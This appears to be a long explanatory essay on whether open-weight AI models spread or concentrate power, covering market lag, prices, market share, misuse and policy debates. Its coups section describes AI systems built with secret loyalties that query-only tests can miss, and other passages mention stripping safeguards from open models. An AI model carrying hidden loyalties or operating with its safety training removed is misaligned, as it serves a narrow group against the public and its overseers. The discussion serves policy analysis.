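Seger and colleagues suggest spreading decisions about AI more widely through citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble the population. An assembly could consider, for example, whether a developer should publish a model with certain abilities. Online platforms such as Pol.is can gather opinions from far more people at low cost. Meta has used public deliberation to help settle difficult questions about its rules, and OpenAI has funded experiments in choosing rules for AI democratically.

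When a company organises such an exercise, it can usually choose the question and ignore the answer, so Seger and colleagues also propose changing who controls the company. One proposal is a "golden share", which can outvote all the other shares. A trust would hold it, and a committee elected by those affected, or drawn at random from the public, would run the trust. Governments could also require developers to get permission before releasing large models.

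Open weights let a dissatisfied user leave the developer's service, but these measures can help people who lack the skill or money to leave, because a public vote can change the rules for them. The measures are easier to undo, however, since a later government can repeal a rule or abolish a board but nobody can take back downloaded weights. A society could have both open models and public decision-making, but the two would conflict whenever an assembly or regulator decided that a developer should not publish its weights.

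### Seizing or keeping political control

Public oversight works only while the government answers to the public. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country, even an established democracy. Their argument is about future systems that are more capable than humans at a broad range of tasks.

Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technical experts, any of whom may refuse to help or warn others. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

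- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts.
- A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

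Open models most directly reduce the power that comes from exclusive access to AI. Suppose only a president's inner circle has a model that can break into nearly any computer network. They can read the opposition's messages and tamper with the electoral commission's records, and their victims may never notice. If a comparable model is public, the electoral commission can use it to find and fix the same weaknesses first, and journalists can use it to examine suspicious files. The president still has more money and staff, but is no longer the only one with access to this ability.

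Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Neither measure requires publishing weights. Giving the legislature, the courts and independent watchdogs access to advanced systems could break a president's monopoly on them without giving every criminal group the same abilities.

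But somebody has to choose who gets access, and that may be the person others need protection from. In June 2026, the government at first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved. Axios also reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers. Nothing in the report suggests that officials were trying to weaken political opponents. But the episodes show that a government can influence who gets the best closed models. A would-be autocrat could use that influence to deny opponents access, which would be much harder to do with published weights.

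Published weights help spread power only if the public model is nearly as good as the private one. People planning a coup would not publish their best model, so the protection would have to come from models that other developers publish. By CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. If AI begins to speed up its own development, an eight-month lag could mean a much larger difference in ability. A group with far more processors could also run many more copies of the same model than its opponents.

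Publishing weights may help outsiders detect a model's secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger found that tests that only query the model can miss them. But outsiders can test only the version the developer publishes, and an army may be using a different one.

Open weights offer little protection against a leader who replaces officials and soldiers with loyal AI systems. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against such misuse. A developer can enforce those rules on a closed model by refusing to serve the leader, but it cannot reliably stop someone from downloading an open model and training it to obey.

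## Has the spread of open models reduced concentration?

An open model weakens a closed developer only if customers could use it for their work instead. That depends on the model's quality and price and, over several years, on whether someone keeps publishing better open models.

### How far open models trail

Analysts usually measure the gap in quality by how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculated this for 3 December 2026 using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

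The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Figures taken on release day therefore make open models look closer than they are for most of the year.

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap for longer. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month figure covers the period since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

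The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on close imitations of them, so private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
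|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model that day | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
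| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Analysts disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each of three eras of language models. It finds that this time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the era of reasoning models, it was 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The analysis of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

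These findings are compatible because an open model can catch up with a former leader while still trailing the current one. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 with stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against relying on benchmarks alone. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Laboratories have better models in-house, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with those. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They also estimate that Anthropic had a finished Mythos model for about 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 spent as long in the laboratory, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 207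 days behind what Anthropic's staff could use, not 93.

The relevant lag depends on the kind of power. For a customer comparing prices, it is the shorter one, because customers can buy only released models. The longer lag applies when someone inside a laboratory or government wants to use AI against others, since that person could have the unreleased model.

### What open and closed models cost

According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. These are list prices per million tokens, and a model with a low list price can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a job or if people have to correct its work.

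Some comparisons show larger savings. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue looked at many models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose. They found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan.

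Prices have also fallen. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, reports measurable price cuts by closed developers after each major open release. We would expect this pattern if open models limit what closed developers can charge. But the timing alone does not show how much of each cut the open release caused, because better chips and software lower everyone's costs and closed developers also compete with one another.

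Open models can also become more expensive. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model. DeepSeek publishes its weights under a permissive licence, so other hosting companies could still charge less.

### Who uses open models

The most quoted figure on concentration is that three companies handle 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs. It dates from December 2025 and comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) used it in September to argue for open models. Its writer works for Reflection, a company that signed the July open letter supporting such models.

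*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) is based on a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies, conducted between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents said what share of their AI work used each model. The team weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and compared the results with published accounts. The shares are therefore estimates of spending in one country in one month. Menlo Ventures, which published the report, is an investor in Anthropic, the company with the largest share.

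| Company | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

OpenAI lost its dominance during these two years, but mostly to other closed developers. Open models' share fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, which Tully and colleagues attribute partly to Meta's failure to release a major new Llama model after April. Chinese open models had about 1%.

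Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …*

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. On Menlo's figures, the three companies contribute 2,770 points to the 2025 score, and the rest of the market can add at most 144. The 2023 score lies between about 2,700 and 3,650, depending on how the remaining 31% of the market was divided. So the market was about as concentrated in 2025 as in 2023, or somewhat less concentrated.

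*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a much larger fall in HHI, from 4,558 to 2,086, which is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. It concludes that the market is correcting itself. However, HHI also falls when one closed developer takes customers from a larger one, as Anthropic did from OpenAI, so a lower HHI is weak evidence that open models caused the change.

#### Tokens and revenue

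Open models do much better on OpenRouter, where switching models is easy. Nagle and Yue found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue there, according to ITPro. The investor Tunguz later reported that open models had 69.1% of tokens. According to Mozilla, in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests of any company for the previous 51 weeks.

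A large share of tokens can still mean a small share of the money. If open models still cost 87% less per token, 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only about 23% of the revenue:

*(69.1 × 0.13) ÷ (69.1 × 0.13 + 30.9) ≈ 0.23*

The same calculation on Nagle and Yue's earlier data gives open models 3% of revenue, close to the 4% they found. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they sign up to compare models. A bank with a long contract for Claude or GPT would not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

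*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, found that customers respond only weakly to price. Open models attracted large volumes of cheap work, while closed developers kept their pricing power on important tasks. Customers seem willing to pay much more for a small advantage when a mistake would be expensive.

Outside OpenRouter, practical obstacles hold open models back. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often complained of infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Habit may contribute too. In mid-2025 Menlo found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model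 from the same company, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

Closed developers have meanwhile grown very fast. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, even as open models caught up more quickly than before. Use of open models also grew. Fireworks, which hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. In a market growing this quickly, open models can gain many users without closed developers losing any.

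### Who supplies the strongest open models

The benefits of open models also depend on a few companies continuing to publish them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open releases since 2023. Meta made four of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral and DeepSeek made two each. Five Chinese companies made nine of the ten since then, and OpenAI made the other. All four from 2026 came from Z.AI or Moonshot. The list reflects one expert's judgement, but OpenRouter's rankings are similar, with Chinese companies having built seven of the eight open models in the top ten.

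Open models have reduced dependence on American companies partly by increasing dependence on Chinese ones. This dependence is milder because businesses keep the models they have downloaded, but they still need someone to publish newer ones.

In late 2026, developers differed on whether to publish their models' weights. The French company Mistral published its Large 4 model in October, as The Next Web reported. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba had also offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025, while it published the weights of many smaller Qwen models.

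A company may publish weights to win users, then keep its best model closed once it can charge for it. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, sees this as the general trend, with exceptions such as DeepSeek, whose licence became more permissive. He worries that rising training costs will leave only a few developers in the West and China, and that the Chinese government might merge its AI companies into one or two, as it did with its train makers. Both concerns are speculative, and the releases from October to December are evidence against a general retreat from open weights so far.

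Licences are a less visible limit. Lambert reports that the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's latest open model require companies that sell access to the models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. The developer can then demand a share of a large host's income or refuse to agree, which weakens the competition between hosts that keeps open models cheap. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms.

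#### Meta's changes of course

A supplier of open models can quickly reverse course, as Meta did. From 2023 it was the best-known American advocate of open models, and its Llama series gave outside developers high-performing models to build on. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 but no major successor during the rest of the year.

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from Llama, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta first sold access to its models with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, and presented itself as a cheaper rival to other closed developers.

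On 10 August Meta changed direction again. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta published a group of small models for laptops the same day and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

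Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the promised release on 15 October, with limited commercial terms. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed.

Commercial interest explains Meta's record better than a settled principle does. Meta published weights when it trailed its rivals and had few sales to lose, and it is withholding the model it hopes will put it ahead. A business that planned around Llama in 2024 could not have foreseen or influenced any of these decisions.

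### What published weights do not share

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known structural objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models allow some scrutiny and reuse, but argue that control of AI depends on computing power, data, skilled labour and routes to customers, none of which come with published weights. Someone who downloads a model still has to buy chips from Nvidia or rent them from a cloud company, and reach customers who already use Microsoft's or Google's software.

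They also argue, as Seger and colleagues do, that openness can strengthen large firms. For example, many outsiders write code for PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models. Companies can also point to open models when they argue against regulation. Garrido-Merchán uses Widder and colleagues' word "openwashing" for the misleading use of the label "open", and treats it and the shortage of computing power as two of the main threats to community control of AI.

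Lambert, who supports and builds open models, describes a similar motive in business terms, saying that big companies want to "commoditize their complements". A complement is something customers buy together with a firm's own product. If models become nearly free, customers have more to spend on the machines that run them. When Amazon publishes Ergo, it may lose some income from selling access to models, but it can earn more by renting computers to Ergo's users. Meta's new model likewise went straight onto the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

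Spending in 2026 supports the part of the objection about computing power. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, published by Fortune in October, reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but no university, hospital or start-up can build on anything like that scale. All four companies also publish open models, so a company can publish them and still increase its lead in computing power.

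Training figures suggest that this lead is easier to overcome than the spending implies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but even if it is off by a lot, Moonshot used far fewer operations.

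But a company that follows the leader cheaply still faces limits. Cloutier and colleagues say that open developers catch up by working out what the leader did and by training on its outputs. Both methods require another developer to have gone first. Even after training, computing power limits how many copies of a model a company can run.

Running a strong model outside large data centres is becoming possible. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. If so, a small firm or newspaper could use the model for its own work without relying on cloud companies, though it could not run a service for millions of users this way.

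#### The critique of both sides

Some critics think the dispute over open and closed models leaves out the important question of corporate power. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares the July letter on open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published four days later. Employees of leading AI companies organised the second letter. Its more than 1,300 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI development.

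Scott argues that the first letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while the second could make the few leading companies indispensable to writing the rules that restrain them. Adaptable models would then be everywhere, but a small group of companies would control the most powerful ones.

This describes the market of late 2026 fairly well, including Meta publishing one model while keeping a better one private. But Scott concludes too quickly that the letters lead to the same future because ownership is missing from them. A business that can choose between six hosts for Kimi K3 is in a stronger position than one with a single supplier, even if the same companies own most of the data centres. The critique is stronger as an argument that open weights are not enough. Governments could address ownership directly by breaking up companies, taxing them or building public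 computing centres, whether or not developers publish weights.

### Why a small market share may be enough

Defenders of open models reply that market share is the wrong measure, because customers' ability to switch is enough to limit prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an open model can limit prices even with no market share, and cites industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" API prices in China since early 2025, including for customers who never switched to it.

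Alderson compares open models to generic medicines. Drug companies cut the price of an old treatment when a generic appears, and make their money from newer treatments that have no generic yet. He argues that if the closed labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, many customers would switch to open models, especially for less demanding work. The comparison also shows the limit of his argument, because patients who need the newest drug still pay whatever its maker charges.

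The evidence on switching makes this threat less credible than the theory suggests. If only a tenth of teams change provider in a year, a closed developer can raise its prices somewhat before many leave. But Menlo measured that rate while prices were falling and upgrades were frequent, when customers had little reason to leave. They could respond quite differently to a sharp price rise.

The second part of the reply is that a released model stays available after its developer changes its mind. In late 2025, more than half a year after Meta's last major release, Llama was still the open model that American businesses used most, but their total use of open models had shrunk over the year. An old model therefore continues to protect customers whose needs stay the same, such as a firm that sorts invoices, but it gives less protection each month to those who need to keep up with competitors.

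### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the prices that customers actually pay, before and after a strong open release. A simple before-and-after comparison is not enough, because AI prices fall anyway. A researcher could instead separate closed models that the new open model can replace from those it can't, and compare the two groups:

*effect = price change where the open model competes − price change where it does not*

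Suppose prices for sorting email fall by 40% in the three months after an open model's release, while prices for difficult research fall by 25%. The difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the model's effect on the price of sorting email. The researcher would have to check that both prices had been falling at the same rate before the release, and that no closed developer launched a cheap rival during those three months. Published price lists would not be enough, since large customers negotiate discounts.

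The structural objection is about who receives the money and who can set terms, so prices alone can't settle it. Settling it would require knowing what share of spending on open models goes to the largest cloud companies and to Nvidia, and how many independent firms can host a leading model at a competitive price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* concludes that competitive pressure currently falls mainly on the model itself, which is one part of a larger bundle that includes distribution, private data and customer relationships. If prices fall after open releases while the same few companies collect a growing share of all AI spending, both the defenders' claim about prices and Widder and colleagues' claim about control are correct.

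DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 is a test of whether its low prices had been holding down what closed developers charged for routine work. If so, those developers should have been able to charge more afterwards, unless other companies kept hosting the same weights at the old price.

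## Could open release make abuse of power easier?

The argument that open models spread power assumes that the people who gain it won't use it against everyone else. Critics doubt this for several reasons. Criminals may misuse models that nobody can monitor or recall. Governments and large companies may benefit far more from a free model than ordinary people do. And a disaster or a collapse in private investment may give governments more control over AI than they have now.

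### Criminals and cheap models

People already misuse open models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have also adapted open language models for malicious tasks. Once one skilled person removes a model's safeguards and shares the altered copy, anyone can download it.

The evidence on cyberattacks is newer and harder to interpret. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026). The attackers used programs in which an AI model does much of the work. Security specialists originally wrote such programs to test an organisation's own defences. The NCSC says they make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, largely because they are easy to obtain and can use "cheap, capable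 open models or illegal API resellers".

Resellers matter for marginal risk because, without open models, some attackers would buy illicit access to closed ones, probably at a higher price and with some chance of being cut off. The NCSC does not say how many attackers used each, so its report is evidence that open models contribute to the rise, but not of how much. The NCSC also says that attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses, that the tools give typical attackers no capability they didn't already have, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

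On this evidence, AI mostly saves attackers time and money. That can still do a lot of harm. A small town council with poor security may have escaped attack for years only because it wasn't worth anyone's effort.

Keeping a model closed does not keep abusers out. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout concludes that governments should press companies to police their APIs, because companies can see suspicious payments and patterns of use before any regulator can. This advice is sensible for closed models, but it can't help with an open model that someone runs on their own machine.

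### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can't rely on refusals once it has published a model's weights, but it can try not to teach the model dangerous skills. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

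The new model scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor with the removal and would have scored 57.5 points higher without it, so the precaution cancelled about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a lower score and publishing the result, but an attacker who upgrades from the old model still gets a much more capable one.

Hacking may be an especially hard skill to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Even for biology, one attempt at filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Someone could also restore the missing knowledge with enough further training, though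 that takes more data and skill than removing a model's refusals.

OpenAI also relied on testing. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, including the deliberate fine-tuning that METR reviewed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed ones. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since.

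Those versions don't show that OpenAI was wrong, because it had tested for exactly that. Özcan and colleagues object more convincingly that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If each developer may publish any model that is no riskier than those already published, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

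### Who can make the most of a free model

People who download the same model can't all do the same things with it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that without costly hardware, open weights "often remain inert for most users".

The hardware is very unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI processors in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%.

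Data can matter even more than processors. Suppose a free model can summarise a phone call and flag political remarks for a tenth of a cent. A security ministry that already records a million calls a day could screen all of them for $1,000 a day, a job that would once have taken thousands of officers. The ministry's opponents can download the same model, but they have no recordings to analyse. Publishing a model can therefore widen the gap in surveillance power between a government and its citizens, even though both get the model free.

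In one documented case, reported by Reuters in November 2024, researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company said a single outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

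In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose owners used ChatGPT to work on the code for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries. The tool itself appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models, and Meta had no way to switch it off.

These cases are evidence that armies and security services use open models, but not that they gained much from them. A government that can get an equally good model from a domestic company gains little when someone publishes one. The governments with the most to gain have money and data and want to monitor their citizens, but have no leading AI developer of their own.

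In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that he most fears an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for military superiority or deep repression. He writes that whether the model is open is irrelevant to this danger, and that the most dangerous model may be trained in secret for China's army and security ministry. If he is right, restricting open models would do little to reduce the danger from the most powerful states.

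In hacking, open models probably help weaker groups more than the strongest states. An NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would use the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations, while most other groups would repurpose commercial and open models. Publishing a model therefore narrows the gap between a leading intelligence agency and a criminal gang. This spreads power more widely, but few people who support that goal want to strengthen criminal gangs.

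### If open models provoke a reaction

Özcan and colleagues warn that "one misuse could end openness altogether" by turning the public against it. After a deadly attack, a government might ban open models and require licenses for the rest. Open release would then have helped concentrate control of AI in a few approved companies.

No open model has caused a disaster on that scale, so this remains a prediction. American officials have considered strong measures even without such a disaster. Last year the Commerce Department weighed restricting dealings with several Chinese AI laboratories, and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as SiliconANGLE reported. But Stout notes that the export restrictions under discussion would not stop an American from downloading a public file, and that a ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with a legal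 exemption for informational materials.

A disaster involving a closed model could provoke the same reaction. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were closed models from OpenAI. The risk of a backlash is therefore a reason to prevent disasters with either kind of model, and it counts against open models only to the extent that they make a disaster more likely.

#### Dean Ball's argument

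Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted a different route to central control. In a post on X after the release of Kimi K3, he called open models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports his warning that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape".

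1. Training a leading model costs a great deal.
2. The developer earns that money back mainly in the few months before rivals catch up.
3. Good open models reduce what it can earn, so investors put less money into the next model.
4. If private investment dries up, AI becomes a public good that the state provides.
5. A state that provides everyone's AI also controls it.

The second step comes from an essay Ball wrote in June, which Willison (2026) quotes. There Ball was criticising government delays to new models, and argued that each week lost eats into the short period in which a laboratory can make its accounts work. Open models would cut into the same period from the other end:

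*profit = monthly earnings while ahead × months ahead − cost of training*

Suppose training costs $5 billion and the model earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, and nothing after that. With a lead of eight months, the developer makes a profit of $3 billion. If the lead falls to four months, the developer loses $1 billion and would have been better off not training the model.

Customers are slow to switch models, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing as open models improved, so Ball's assumption that earnings stop when an open model catches up is weak. Ball could still be right about the direction of the effect, since even a gradual loss of earnings makes the next model harder to finance.

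Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that the best models are valuable and that free ones will destroy the investment needed to build them. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they switch, the extra quality wasn't worth the price. But both claims can be true. A model may be worth a lot for four months and much less afterwards, so customers can value the lead highly even if it is too short to cover the cost of training. Stout is more convincing on the fourth step. Linux is free, yet private companies pay for much of its development because they make money from products that depend on it.

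In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agrees with Ball that open models reduce the profits of leading laboratories and will slow their investment. Ball finds this alarming, but Lambert considers it good for society because it leaves less power with a few companies and gives everyone more time to deal with new capabilities. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

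Some supporters of open models want the state to provide more AI. In a summary of *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Public AI says that open-source efforts will not democratise access to AI without public institutions. Its examples include Japan's ABCI computing centre and a Swedish public language model. But a country can have both public and private computing centres. Ball's last step requires the state to become the only provider, and nothing in the economics of open models makes that likely.

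### Do defenders need the same models?

The usual reply to worries about misuse is that open models also help the people under attack. Hugging Face turned to an open model when closed ones refused to help it analyse the July break-in. Stout notes that billions of devices need protection and that a subscription to a leading closed model costs $200 a month. Open models that run locally may be the only affordable way to check that many devices for fraudulent emails or suspicious activity. DARPA, the American military's research agency, released the automated defence systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

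Defenders have become faster at finding flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a fix protects only the machines that have it installed. An attacker needs just one unpatched machine, and can let an AI program search for it without worrying much about the program's mistakes. A hospital can't let a program experiment so freely on systems that keep patients alive. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

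Amodei expects biology to be worse. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even if everything goes well. He therefore rejects the July open letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The letter's argument is reasonable for software, where the same model can find a flaw and write the fix within hours, but not for a pandemic, where people still have to be vaccinated.

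### Would restriction push development out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models can make AI less safe, because people without a supervised alternative will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and copies running on private machines, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox. If a ministry in a poorer country can't download a model, for instance, it would have to send its data to a foreign company or use a model from an unofficial source.

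The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The first case concerns physical chips rather than files, and the second concerns ordinary employees who want to save time. Both show people evading restrictions, but neither shows how much dangerous use would continue if developers stopped publishing their best models. A restriction that most people evade may still stop the least determined attackers.

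Gomes has firmer evidence for the narrower point that keeping a model's weights private doesn't remove the danger of someone undoing its safety training. Researchers have done this cheaply to a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, though the developer can at least withdraw that service.

Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware instead of restricting models. Chips could record large training runs or limit unverified jobs, overseen by an international body with a role like the nuclear inspectorate's. This could allow wide access to weights with some supervision. But older chips lack these features, and Gomes acknowledges the risk to civil liberties. Whoever could stop the world's processors from running an unapproved model would also hold the kind of power that publishing weights is supposed to prevent.

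### What the developers want

Anthropic is the leading laboratory most often accused of wanting to ban open models. Amodei says in his statement that the company has never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepts that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

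He also asks for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against companies that copy models by collecting their outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

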